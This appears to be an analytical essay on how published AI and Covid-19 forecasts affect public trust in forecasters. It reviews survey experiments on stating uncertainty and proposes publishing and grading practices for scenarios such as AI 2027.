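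A tornado warning expires within about an hour and another soon follows, so people learn from experience how much to trust the source. They also know what a tornado looks like. Readers of *AI 2027* will have to wait until the end of 2027 and may then disagree about whether the predicted event has happened. The weather studies are therefore much better evidence about repeated AI warnings than about one long scenario, but they do suggest that one false alarm should not destroy an audience's willingness to listen.

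### Revised projections during Covid-19

During the pandemic, people saw scientists change their projections within weeks. *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. The experiments varied how the text described the uncertainty of Covid-19 projections, whether the projections had changed, and who criticised them.

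Playing down uncertainty could raise short-term support for policies based on the science. When projections were later reversed, that gain could shrink and trust in science could fall. But emphasising uncertainty also reduced trust in some contexts. Scientists therefore had to weigh a small loss now against a possible larger one later, and the experiments do not show that being open about uncertainty is always the better choice.

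Criticism of COVID-19 models by Democratic politicians reduced public trust more than criticism by Republicans. People may have expected Republicans to attack the models and been surprised when Democrats did. If so, criticism of an AI scenario by people who share its authors' worries might do more damage than mockery from their usual opponents. This is a guess, because the researchers were studying party politics at a particular moment. PsyPost's *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust* quotes a warning that three or four more months of the pandemic might have changed the results.

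Few people in a British survey said that revised advice lowered their trust. In July 2021, McCabe and Donnelly asked 504 people how they felt when the government changed its advice because of new scientific evidence (*Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*, 2023). Of these, 44% said they trusted the advice more, 13% trusted it less, and 42% felt no different. But the question included a good reason for the change. A newspaper reader who sees that an expert has "delayed" the end of humanity gets no such explanation and may suspect that the expert was guessing all along.

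The same people rated the use of models in health policy more highly than they remembered doing before the pandemic, and the share giving it at least 8 out of 10 for reliability rose from 30% to 44%. But the share with no trust in the government's health advice also rose, from 10% to 25%. Many said they trusted scientists but not politicians. A long public argument about forecasts can apparently increase trust in the forecasters while reducing trust in the people who act on the forecasts.

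Trust in scientists also rose in a larger survey. In *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,035 British adults in June 2021. A third said they trusted scientists more than at the start of the pandemic, and only 7% trusted them less. Trust in geologists, who were not involved with Covid-19, stayed the same for 90%, so the rise did not apply to every kind of scientist.

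But trust also became more polarised. People who had distrusted genetic scientists before the pandemic were more likely to say that their distrust had grown. Average trust can therefore rise while a hostile minority becomes more hostile, and this minority may be the most likely to quote a failed forecast years later.

An earlier survey, reported in *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists* (Gooberman-Hill, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found a different trend. It questioned 2,025 adults in England in November 2020, as the second lockdown began. Their trust in scientific information about the virus was generally lower than they remembered it being in March. About half thought the information conveyed little or none of the uncertainty in the science.

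The most obvious difference between November 2020 and June 2021 was the arrival of vaccines. Radrizzani and colleagues found a larger rise in trust in drug companies when the question mentioned Pfizer, which made a Covid vaccine, than when it mentioned GlaxoSmithKline, which was not in the news for one. Scientists probably gained trust because they had solved a problem, and that gain could easily have hidden a loss caused by changing projections. All three British surveys also relied on people's memories of how they used to feel. They give no reason to think that revisions ruin trust in science, but are only weak evidence that revisions are harmless.

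People who forecast AI can't count on a similar success, because a warning that proves right could mean a disaster, while a wrong one may be followed by no visible event.

### Stating a range

Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Five experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) suggest that the effect depends on how they admit it. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or past global warming. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

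The table combines the first four experiments, which had 4,249 participants in total. Each number is the change, in standard deviations, compared with a single figure.

| What people rated | With a range | With a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number is | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A fall of 0.15 standard deviations is small. A randomly chosen person who saw only the number would trust it more than someone who saw the range about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. For someone who read the sentence about uncertainty instead of seeing the range, the figure is about 65%. The range barely reduced trust in the source.

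The fifth experiment used a real article on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, neither the word "estimated" nor the range reduced trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

Two of the smaller findings matter a good deal for scenarios. Adding "estimated" or "around" to a number did not make people think it was more uncertain, so readers seem not to notice mild hedges. They could blame an author who relies on "may" or "roughly" for a miss as much as they would blame a confident forecaster. Doubling or halving the range also had little effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers may therefore notice that an author has given a range for the arrival of AGI, but not whether it spans five years or fifty.

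These experiments concerned facts about the past and present, and people might react differently to forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested this with Covid-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They first gave 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number but had no significant effect on trust in its source.

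In a later experiment, 2,309 British people saw either the average number of deaths per day in the past week or a projection for the next one. The projection was 591, and some people also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. People thought the projection was more uncertain than the past average but trusted it just as much, and the range did not significantly lower trust in the number or its source. A bare statement that the number could be higher or lower again reduced trust in the number. No wording raised trust, so this study supports giving ranges only because they reduce trust very little.

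Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on projected Covid-19 deaths, in which giving a range reduced general trust in scientists. So the evidence is mixed even on the same subject, although their own sample was large and the effects they found were small.

Lauren Howe and colleagues gave a nationally representative sample of Americans a scientist's most likely estimate of sea-level rise, alone, with a worst case, or with both a best and a worst case. Adding both cases increased trust, but adding only the worst case did not. Scientific American's *To Encourage Climate Action, Talk Up the Benefits of Adaptation* quotes the study's statement that "focusing only on how bad things can get may not be effective".

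Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. This removed the benefit of the range. It also cut the share of people with high trust in scientists by 4.9 percentage points compared with those who saw only the most likely estimate, according to PreventionWeb's *USA Stanford research shows how uncertainty scientific predictions can help and harm*. Howe suggested in a Stanford University (2019) release that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable bounds without overwhelming people with factors that nobody can quantify. This advice may help keep trust, but it would mislead readers if the largest danger is the part nobody can quantify. AI forecasters face this problem more than most, because they know little about what would follow superintelligence.

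An average can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in some earlier studies of environmental health risks, 25 to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

Prior beliefs may explain some of this variation. In two online experiments, one on Covid vaccines (600 people) and one on extreme weather (1,001 people), stating uncertainty lowered trust when the evidence agreed with what people already believed and raised it when the evidence contradicted them. If this holds for AI, stating uncertainty would make a scenario more credible to sceptics and slightly less credible to people who are already worried. But van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared readers with different attitudes to immigration, so the effect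 may depend on the topic.

### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

In all of these experiments on ranges, people answered before they could learn whether the number was right. The experiments therefore don't test the main argument for stating uncertainty, which is that an author whose forecast misses is better off if the audience knew a miss was possible.

Experiments on witnesses come closer to testing this. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged testimony in a court case. At first, they believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one. But a witness who got a detail wrong lost more credibility if they had been sure of it, and the less confident witness could end up more credible. People seem to judge witnesses on whether they know the limits of their knowledge, as well as on how often they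 are right.

In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that people who could see how accurate advisers had been gave low ratings to those who were confident and wrong. When the advisers' record was missing or cost money to see, confident advisers had more influence whether they were right or not. People were also less willing to pay to check an adviser who sounded confident.

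This second result suggests a disadvantage for cautious forecasters, because the main claim of a long-range scenario can't be checked for years, and the confident author will probably have more influence in the meantime. A confident author who is wrong loses credibility only if the audience is still paying attention when the date passes and remembers the forecast. Ehrlich's career fits this well, since he was famous for his certainty throughout the decade in which the famines were supposed to happen. Participants in these experiments also learned of errors within minutes, which left little time for an author to explain them or for newspapers to change what people remembered.

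### What forecasters say about their profession

Some forecasters believe that misses hurt their whole field. For *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2025), Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 academics and practitioners in areas including retail, public health and humanitarian aid. One business professor said that errors and overconfidence damage the profession because people then dismiss reliable forecasts too: "All forecasts get tarred with the same brush." A professor of infectious disease said that as wrong forecasts accumulated during Covid-19, it became easy to say that all forecasts were useless, "even though that's not a rational thing to conclude".

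Another interviewee, a researcher, said that public health staff would not let them publish flu forecasts during the season, only analyses after it had ended, because the staff feared criticism and a loss of trust. Some staff thought a wide range would look like an admission that they didn't know what was going on. The experiments on numerical ranges suggest that this fear is mostly unjustified, but it can still keep useful forecasts private.

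These interviews provide testimony about damage but don't measure it. The researchers chose people with a lot to say about forecasting and asked them directly about the harm it causes. The interviewees were also the people who received the complaints, so they may overestimate how many others share the complainers' view.

### Trust in a whole field

None of the experiments above used a forecast about AI, and almost none followed the same people for years. They mostly measured trust in a number, an adviser, an institution or scientists in general. The survey by Cologna et al. (2025) asked people in 68 countries 12 questions about scientists' competence, integrity, openness and benevolence. According to *The surprising truth about trust in science*, the average score was 3.6 out of 5, but the survey did not distinguish between fields.

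Even a survey about the right field might miss the damage. Suppose 5% of the public knows about a scenario and a fifth of those people stop trusting AI researchers when it fails. The share of the public who trust AI researchers would fall by one percentage point, less than the usual margin of error of 2 to 3 points in a survey of 2,000 people. If the 5% included most of the officials and journalists who deal with AI, the loss could matter a great deal without showing up in a poll of the public.

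Sobkowicz gives a similar warning about science as a whole in *Below the Surface* (2026). He argues that high average trust can hide pockets of distrust and slowly accumulating damage, and that nobody has yet built reliable early-warning indicators. His fear of a sudden collapse is speculative, as he largely concedes, but he is right that high average trust offers little reassurance.

Some researchers have begun to study trust in particular fields. The preregistered plan for a *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* covers one country and tests messages intended to raise trust, not what happens when a prominent forecast fails.

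The studies agree most that a plausible cause makes an outcome seem likelier, that recent errors count for more than old ones, and that giving a numerical range usually reduces trust in a forecaster only slightly. They also suggest that false alarms and revisions rarely destroy trust by themselves. It is much less certain how these effects combine when a single scenario becomes famous, its authors revise it several times, and the date it predicted passes.

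*AI 2027* offers an unusual chance to test how a published scenario affects later trust. Researchers could recruit people now who have never heard of it and randomly assign them to read the story alone, the story with its authors' probabilities, or nothing. They could then ask the same people at the end of 2027, and again a few years later, how much they trust the authors, other AI researchers and a new warning from someone else.

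## How to publish an AI scenario so that trust survives any outcome

The event at the centre of an AI scenario may happen on time, happen late, never happen, or be prevented by governments that heeded the warning. Authors can't know which in advance, so they need publishing practices that, in all four cases, lead readers to change their trust by about as much as the evidence justifies. Authors who were badly wrong should lose trust, and a practice that shielded them from this would mislead readers.

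On the predicted date, three of the four outcomes look the same because nothing has happened. Nobody can yet tell whether the event is late, will never come, or was prevented by government action. The authors will be tempted to choose the most flattering explanation, so they need to publish the criteria for distinguishing these cases before that date.

Forecasters can lose credibility even when they are right on time. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, a reader cited Peter Schiff, an investment broker who had warned about the American housing bubble since 2006. Television networks had him on constantly after the crash, but by this reader's account they stopped inviting him once people decided that his remedies, such as a return to gold, were those of a crank. A correct forecast is good evidence that its authors saw the danger, but much weaker evidence that they know what to do about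 it.

The table gives a judgement of how each practice would affect trust. Researchers have measured few of these effects directly.

| Practice | On time | Late | Never | Averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, mode and median beside the title | Costs a little credit | Helps a lot | Helps until well past the median | Helps |
| No year in the title | Costs a little credit | Helps a lot | Helps at first | Helps |
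| Forecasts, assumptions and illustration marked apart | Stops authors claiming lucky details | Limits critics to real forecasts | Limits critics to real forecasts | Shows which assumption changed |
| Dissenting forecasts printed | Shares the credit | Helps the field | Helps the field | Little effect |
| Separate forecast if governments act | Little effect | Little effect | Exposes a false excuse | Essential |
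| Financial stakes disclosed | Helps, as the authors may profit | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Fixed grading rules, outside grader | Makes the success believable | Records the miss fairly | Hurts, deservedly | Helps if the grader checks what governments did |
| Scheduled updates of one statistic | Little effect | Helps a lot | Shows the retreat early | Helps |
| Public corrections of press errors | Little effect | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a little |
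| Bets | Win money, if money still matters | Lose money | Lose money | Lose unfairly unless the terms cover it |

### Before publication

*AI 2027* disclosed its mode in a footnote and gave no year for its median. When a reader later accused Daniel Kokotajlo of telling everyone they had a year or two left, he replied that the authors' medians had been later than 2027. His own was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was "2030 or 2032 iirc". Newspaper readers can't be expected to know a figure that the lead author had to recall from memory. The reader answered that 2027 had become the team's "claim to fame" and suggested putting a tracker of its forecasts on the front page.

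The front page should give the probability that the central event happens by the date in the story. It should also say, in one sentence, that the chance of the whole story coming true is close to zero. When a scenario is published without a probability, as RCP8.5 was, readers can supply their own. The experiments on numerical ranges suggest that stating uncertainty reduces trust only slightly, and the experiments on witnesses suggest that it limits the damage from an error.

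Someone who sees only the title will miss all of this, so it is usually better to leave the year out of it. If authors do include a year, it should be one that such a reader can fairly hold them to, which probably means a year by which they think the event is at least 80 or 90% likely. Many forecasters have no such year, because they think there is a sizeable chance that the event will never happen. For others, the year may be so distant that the title no longer works as a warning.

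Authors should also mark which sentences they expect to be judged on. Kokotajlo told Collier that the team behind *AI 2027* "had to make a bunch of stuff up". That is normal in a story, but readers can't tell the invented parts from the forecasts. One kind of line in the margin could mark the forecasts and another the assumptions they depend on, with unmarked text serving as illustration. The marks would also stop authors from later claiming credit for an invented detail that happened to come true. They need to be easy to see, since people in the experiments barely noticed words like "estimated". Nobody has tested whether readers would remember the marks.

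Printing a dissenting forecast mainly protects the field. FutureSearch expected the superhuman coder in 2032, but its estimate was in a supporting paper that few visitors to the *AI 2027* website will have opened. If it had been on the front page, anyone writing about a miss would have seen that other forecasters had expected one. But a team that prints five forecasts can always say that one of them was right, so it should name one official forecast for grading.

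The authors should then say what they would expect if governments took a specific action by a specific date. A condition like "unless the world wakes up" is useless because nobody can check later whether it was met. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues ask how far forecasters can foresee people's reactions to a forecast. Authors often can't, but they can still say which reaction would change their numbers.

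Disclosing financial stakes takes almost no effort and guards against the suspicion that a warning is a sales pitch. Sceptical readers can use the disclosure to judge how far to discount the author, but admirers may treat it as an investment tip, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's followers did with his fund's filings.

### Grading, updates and bets

The State of AI Report is a good example of public grading. Each year it makes about ten predictions, each with a named event, threshold or deadline. The next year it grades them as hits, partial hits or misses and gives a reason for each verdict, never changing the original wording. By the 2026 edition, it had graded 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

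| How partial hits count | All 69 predictions | The 10 made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As misses | 48% | 20% |
| As half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| As hits | 67% | 70% |

How partial hits are counted hardly affects the eight-year record, but it determines whether 2025 was a terrible year or a very good one. The report's authors grade the predictions themselves and advise readers to treat the partial hits with "appropriate suspicion". Scenario writers could avoid most of this ambiguity by making claims that can't be half true.

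Scenario publishers could also copy how the State of AI Report handles predictions that come true late. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It marked this a miss in 2019 and has not changed the grade, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. It now mentions that the event came later, so readers can see that the idea was right but the date was wrong.

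A hit rate can't show calibration, because a forecaster can raise it by predicting only safe things. A scenario with stated probabilities could use the Brier score, which allows for this. The report makes the same point about hit rates and states a preference for unlikely events. It is unknown whether the grading has made anyone trust the report more, but the record shows that a publisher can admit that a third of a report's predictions failed and still bring out the next edition.

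Performance reviews of forecasts are uncommon. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues found little general guidance on avoiding harm from forecasts. They cite one notable exception, a set of ten principles from marine ecology that includes performance reviews.

Outside graders remove the conflict of interest, but their choice of forecasts can skew the results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a written rule, dated evidence and a history of changes for each forecast it covers. By August it had settled five of 12 forecasts, with one hit and four misses. These results are weak evidence about forecasters in general because AI Forecast Ledger chooses the "loudest" predictions.

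The ledger lists as a miss the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". It scores the claim by jobs, and the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. This shows that Hinton gave bad advice when he said to stop training radiologists. It doesn't show whether his claim about performance was also wrong, because hospitals might hire more radiologists even if machines read scans better.

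The ledger's one hit is also much weaker evidence than it sounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet against Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. But Yudkowsky had put the chance at only about 16%, against Christiano's 8%. A reader who trusted them equally before the result should now have 67% confidence in Yudkowsky's view on this question.

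Authors should write the rules for judging their forecasts before publication, then let someone else apply them. The rules should also allow for changes in the data source. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that scenario authors could use to check their forecasts, now uses a larger set of tasks than in 2025, and METR warns that it may skip some models. A rule that relies on METR's data should specify the version and a substitute source.

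Updates work best on fixed dates. If authors publish only when they change their minds, every update looks like a retreat or an alarm. A schedule lets them also report that their view has not changed. The appliedAI Institute, a European organisation, planned for updates in a set of 36-month AI projections, which includes a chapter on how often to update them, what should trigger a revision and how to number the versions.

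Each update should lead with the same statistic for the same milestone. The AI Futures Project published three updates between April and November 2026, but over the year its emphasis moved from AGI to the Automated Coder and then to the Superhuman AI Researcher. The shift was reasonable because nearer milestones are easier to forecast, but it left journalists without a single forecast to track. Newspapers had already compared the wrong numbers in January. The team rightly corrected them in public, though a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the headline.

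Bets are the most overrated practice. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, one reader challenged the claim that there was a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. The reader wrote that anyone who believed it should be willing to risk $1,000 to win $3,000. At 25%, the average gain from this bet is zero, so a sincere believer has no reason to accept. The outcome would also depend on whether employment in such jobs was collapsing by the end of 2027, and AI might be able to do a job long before employers replaced anyone. If the chance of a collapse that soon was 10%, the believer would lose $600 on average.

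Winning a bet is also little use after a catastrophe. Yudkowsky avoided this problem in a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him in advance and gets back more if AI hasn't killed everyone by 2030. The bet shows that Yudkowsky was sincere, which is the most a bet can show. A small bet on a side question can become more famous than the forecast itself, as happened when Julian Simon won his bet with Paul Ehrlich.

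### Stories, branches and plans

A single vivid story gets the most attention but loses the most credibility if its date passes and the events haven't happened. Adding branches reduces that risk only if they differ in timing. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they share the same timeline until late 2027, so they allow for uncertainty about the outcome but not the timing. A third branch in which progress took until 2032 would have protected the authors' credibility much better, though it would have made the scenario less engaging.

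Official bodies publish several scenarios at once and usually decline to say how likely each one is. In February 2026, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues described four scenarios for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates in these scenarios, and they judged all four plausible. They also estimated the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete at least half the time in mid-2030.

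| OECD scenario | Software task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | 2 days |
| Progress continues | 24 days |

The stalled scenario capped AI at twice the task length it could manage at the time of the analysis, which used information up to October 2025. But by February 2026, the month the paper came out, METR's estimate had already reached 12 hours, three times that cap. Other parts of the stalled scenario, such as its clumsy robots, could still hold. If the two days in the "slow" scenario are working days of eight hours, that scenario allowed task length to grow by only another third in more than four years.

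The numbers make this set better than most because readers can see when a branch fails. But without probabilities, they can't tell how much the failure should count against the forecasters. The stalled scenario's failure would have been a real error if it had been given a 25% chance, but a trivial one at 2%. A set of scenarios that covers everything from a plateau to superintelligence is almost certain to include something close to what happens, so it can survive any outcome without giving readers a reason to trust it.

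The METR figure comes from the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a British set of five scenarios for testing government policies. *AI Scenarios 2030* did not set out to estimate how likely each scenario is. It also assumes that the British government does not intervene. That makes sense for testing policies, but readers could misuse the scenarios as they misused RCP8.5, by treating a future without new policy as the expected one.

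The set contains forecasts despite its label. In the foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes that the scenarios "are not predictions", and in the next sentence that AI will clearly have "a profound impact by 2030". The first key finding is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase". Critics could fairly quote these forecasts if progress stopped.

An annex explains how each scenario differs from its predecessor in a set the office developed in 2023 and published in 2025. For example, "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". The record of changes is useful, but this explanation is a judgement about likelihood, which the document was supposed to avoid. The annex also dates the earlier report inconsistently, with January 2024, April 2024 and April 2025 all appearing across its headings and the table of contents.

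In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project tried another format. *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, describes a deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and early coverage described it similarly. Axios' *First look* (2026) called it a "prescription" and a "proposal", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) called it a "wish list". This is encouraging, though two launch articles are thin evidence and Astral Codex Ten is written by a co-author of *AI 2027*. The coverage probably matched the announcement because the word "plan" appears prominently in the subtitle.

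Someone who sees only the title "AI 2040" could easily conclude that the authors expect superintelligence in 2040, which is the opposite of the impression they want to give. In the story, it would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. That 2030 date is also a forecast, and labeling the scenario a recommendation doesn't excuse the date if it turns out wrong.

A plan can fail because nobody adopts it. Kokotajlo told Axios it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. That is reasonable, but the announcement calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for" without giving a probability. One reader objected that the plan never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, and asked for a list of its political assumptions. The recommendation would be easier to judge if it came with a probability that governments will try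 the plan and another that it will work if they do.

### A front page and its later notices

Suppose five authors publish an invented scenario called *The Long Blackout* in January 2027. Their front page could read:

> In this story, AI agents break into American power companies in 2028 and leave a million people without electricity for a day. If the law stays as it is, we think there is a 30% chance of such an attack by the end of 2028, though one of us puts it at 5%. Under the present law, 2028 is the most likely single year, but there is only an even chance of an attack by the end of 2030. If Congress makes power companies take their control systems off the internet by the end of 2027, we think the chance of an attack by the end of 2028 is 8%. A solid line in the margin marks a forecast and a dotted line marks an assumption. We made up the rest. Two of us own shares in a computer security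 company. A university group that we don't pay will grade the official forecasts in January 2029, using the rules on page 2.

If the attack comes in 2028, the notice in January 2029 could say:

> The attack last June met the conditions we set. We had given it a 30% chance, so we were partly lucky. We thought a foreign government would be behind it, but it was a criminal gang. The attack doesn't prove that the law we wanted would have stopped it.

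If there is no attack and no law, the authors can't know whether the event is late or will never come, so both cases need the same notice:

> There has been no such attack. We had given it a 30% chance, so this counts slightly against us. We have moved our middle estimate from 2030 to 2033 only because two years have passed. If there is still no attack by the end of 2033, we will withdraw the forecast and say that we misjudged the danger.

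The move to 2033 follows from the original figures if the authors gave a 65% chance of an attack by the end of that year. Once they discard the 30% for 2027 and 2028, half of the remaining 70% falls by the end of 2033. Explaining this in the notice makes it harder for a newspaper to report that the experts changed their minds.

If Congress passes the law, they could write:

> Congress passed the law in October 2027, and there has been no attack. We had given an attack an 8% chance in this case. We can't show that the law prevented one. The graders will check whether attempted break-ins fell most at the companies that complied first.

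This last notice has to be modest. By the authors' own figures, the law cuts the number of attacks from 30 to 8 in every 100 cases. That leaves 92 cases with no attack, and the law made the difference in 22 of them, so there is only about a 24% chance that it had prevented an attack by then.

Suppose a rival had given the attack a 3% chance with or without the law, and a reader trusted both sides equally. The reader's belief in the authors should rise to 91% if the attack comes on time. It should fall to 42% if nothing happens under the old law and to 49% under the new one. If the attack doesn't come on time, only waiting longer can show whether it is late or never coming. If the rival had given an attack a 10% chance by the end of 2033 and none has happened by then, belief in the authors should be down to about 28%, and they will already have promised to admit it.

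### Objections to caution

The title matters more than any caveat, because most readers will never see the front page, and a number printed beside a story may do little to change the impression the story leaves. The front-page statement still gives honest journalists something to quote and settles later arguments about what the authors claimed. A later clarification can't do either nearly as well.

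Authors also can't prevent hostile quotation. Reviewers misread *The Limits to Growth* within weeks, and President Trump attributed to the IPCC an admission it never made. Careful wording won't win over someone who wants a quotation to mock, but it can still affect people who check the source. It also deprives critics of their best material, quotations that are both embarrassing and accurate.

Losing attention is a more serious drawback. Suppose a bold version of a warning reaches 100 people and a cautious version reaches 70. The authors think the event has a 20% chance of happening, but readers of the bold version think the authors are 90% sure. Both audiences start with 50% trust in the authors. If influence is the number of readers multiplied by their trust, the bold warning scores 50 and the cautious one 35.

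If the date then passes without the event, belief falls to 9% among the bold version's readers and 45% among the cautious version's, by the arithmetic in the opening section. A second warning to the same people scores 9 for the bold version and about 32 for the cautious one. If the event comes on time, there is no second warning. Averaged over both possibilities, the cautious version scores only slightly higher, 60 to 57. If it lost 40% of the readers instead of 30%, the bold version would score higher, 57 to 52.

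A bold scenario sometimes influences people more than a cautious one, but it does so by making readers believe something its authors don't. Boldness is also least necessary when the danger is close, because the forecasters' real estimate is then alarming enough. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project thought it more likely than not that AI would take over AI research the next year, and it could have put that in a headline without exaggerating.

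Kokotajlo described a "double bind" in which some people accuse him of panicking and others say he must not believe his own forecast because he isn't doing enough about it. Publishers of a scenario can't write a front page that satisfies both groups.

Guarding a reputation can also make forecasts worse. An author who fears being wrong can write that something is "strikingly plausible", which no outcome can refute, or can stay close to what everyone else predicts, so that any error is shared. The researchers whose median date for AI solving a major mathematics problem was 2054 shared their error. Authors who leave the year out of the title and print several dissenting views could become just as vague. Fixed dates and a single official forecast help prevent this. Scoring probabilities against those of other forecasters also helps, because it rewards someone who disagrees with the consensus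 and is right.

| Practice | Failure it guards against | Evidence | Main cost | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, mode and median beside the title | Readers assume near certainty | Good for ranges, untested on scenarios | Less drama | Yes |
| No year in the title | People judge the field by one date | Reactions to *AI 2027* | Less attention | Yes, for forecasts |
| Forecasts, assumptions and illustration marked apart | Fans and critics score invented details | Anecdotal | Clutter | Yes |
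| Dissenting forecasts | One team's miss becomes everyone's | Weak | A blurred message | With one official forecast |
| Separate forecast if governments act | "Our warning prevented it" as an excuse | Sound in theory | Two numbers to misquote | Yes |
| Financial stakes disclosed | Suspicion of a sales pitch | Little | May advertise the investment | Yes |
| Fixed grading, outside grader | Authors grade themselves kindly | Works in practice, effect on trust unmeasured | Work, and public misses | Yes, with the authors' own rules |
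| Scheduled updates of one statistic | Revisions look like retreats | The "delay" headlines | Ties authors to an ageing measure | Yes |
| Public corrections | A false account becomes the record | Weak | Few people see them | Yes, but expect little |
| Bets | Doubts about sincerity | Weak | The result may hang on a side issue | Optional |

Authors who can't do all of this should start with the title, the probability, the forecast for a world in which governments act, and the grading rules, because they can't add these later. A probability first published after the forecast has failed looks like an excuse, but updates and corrections can begin at any time.
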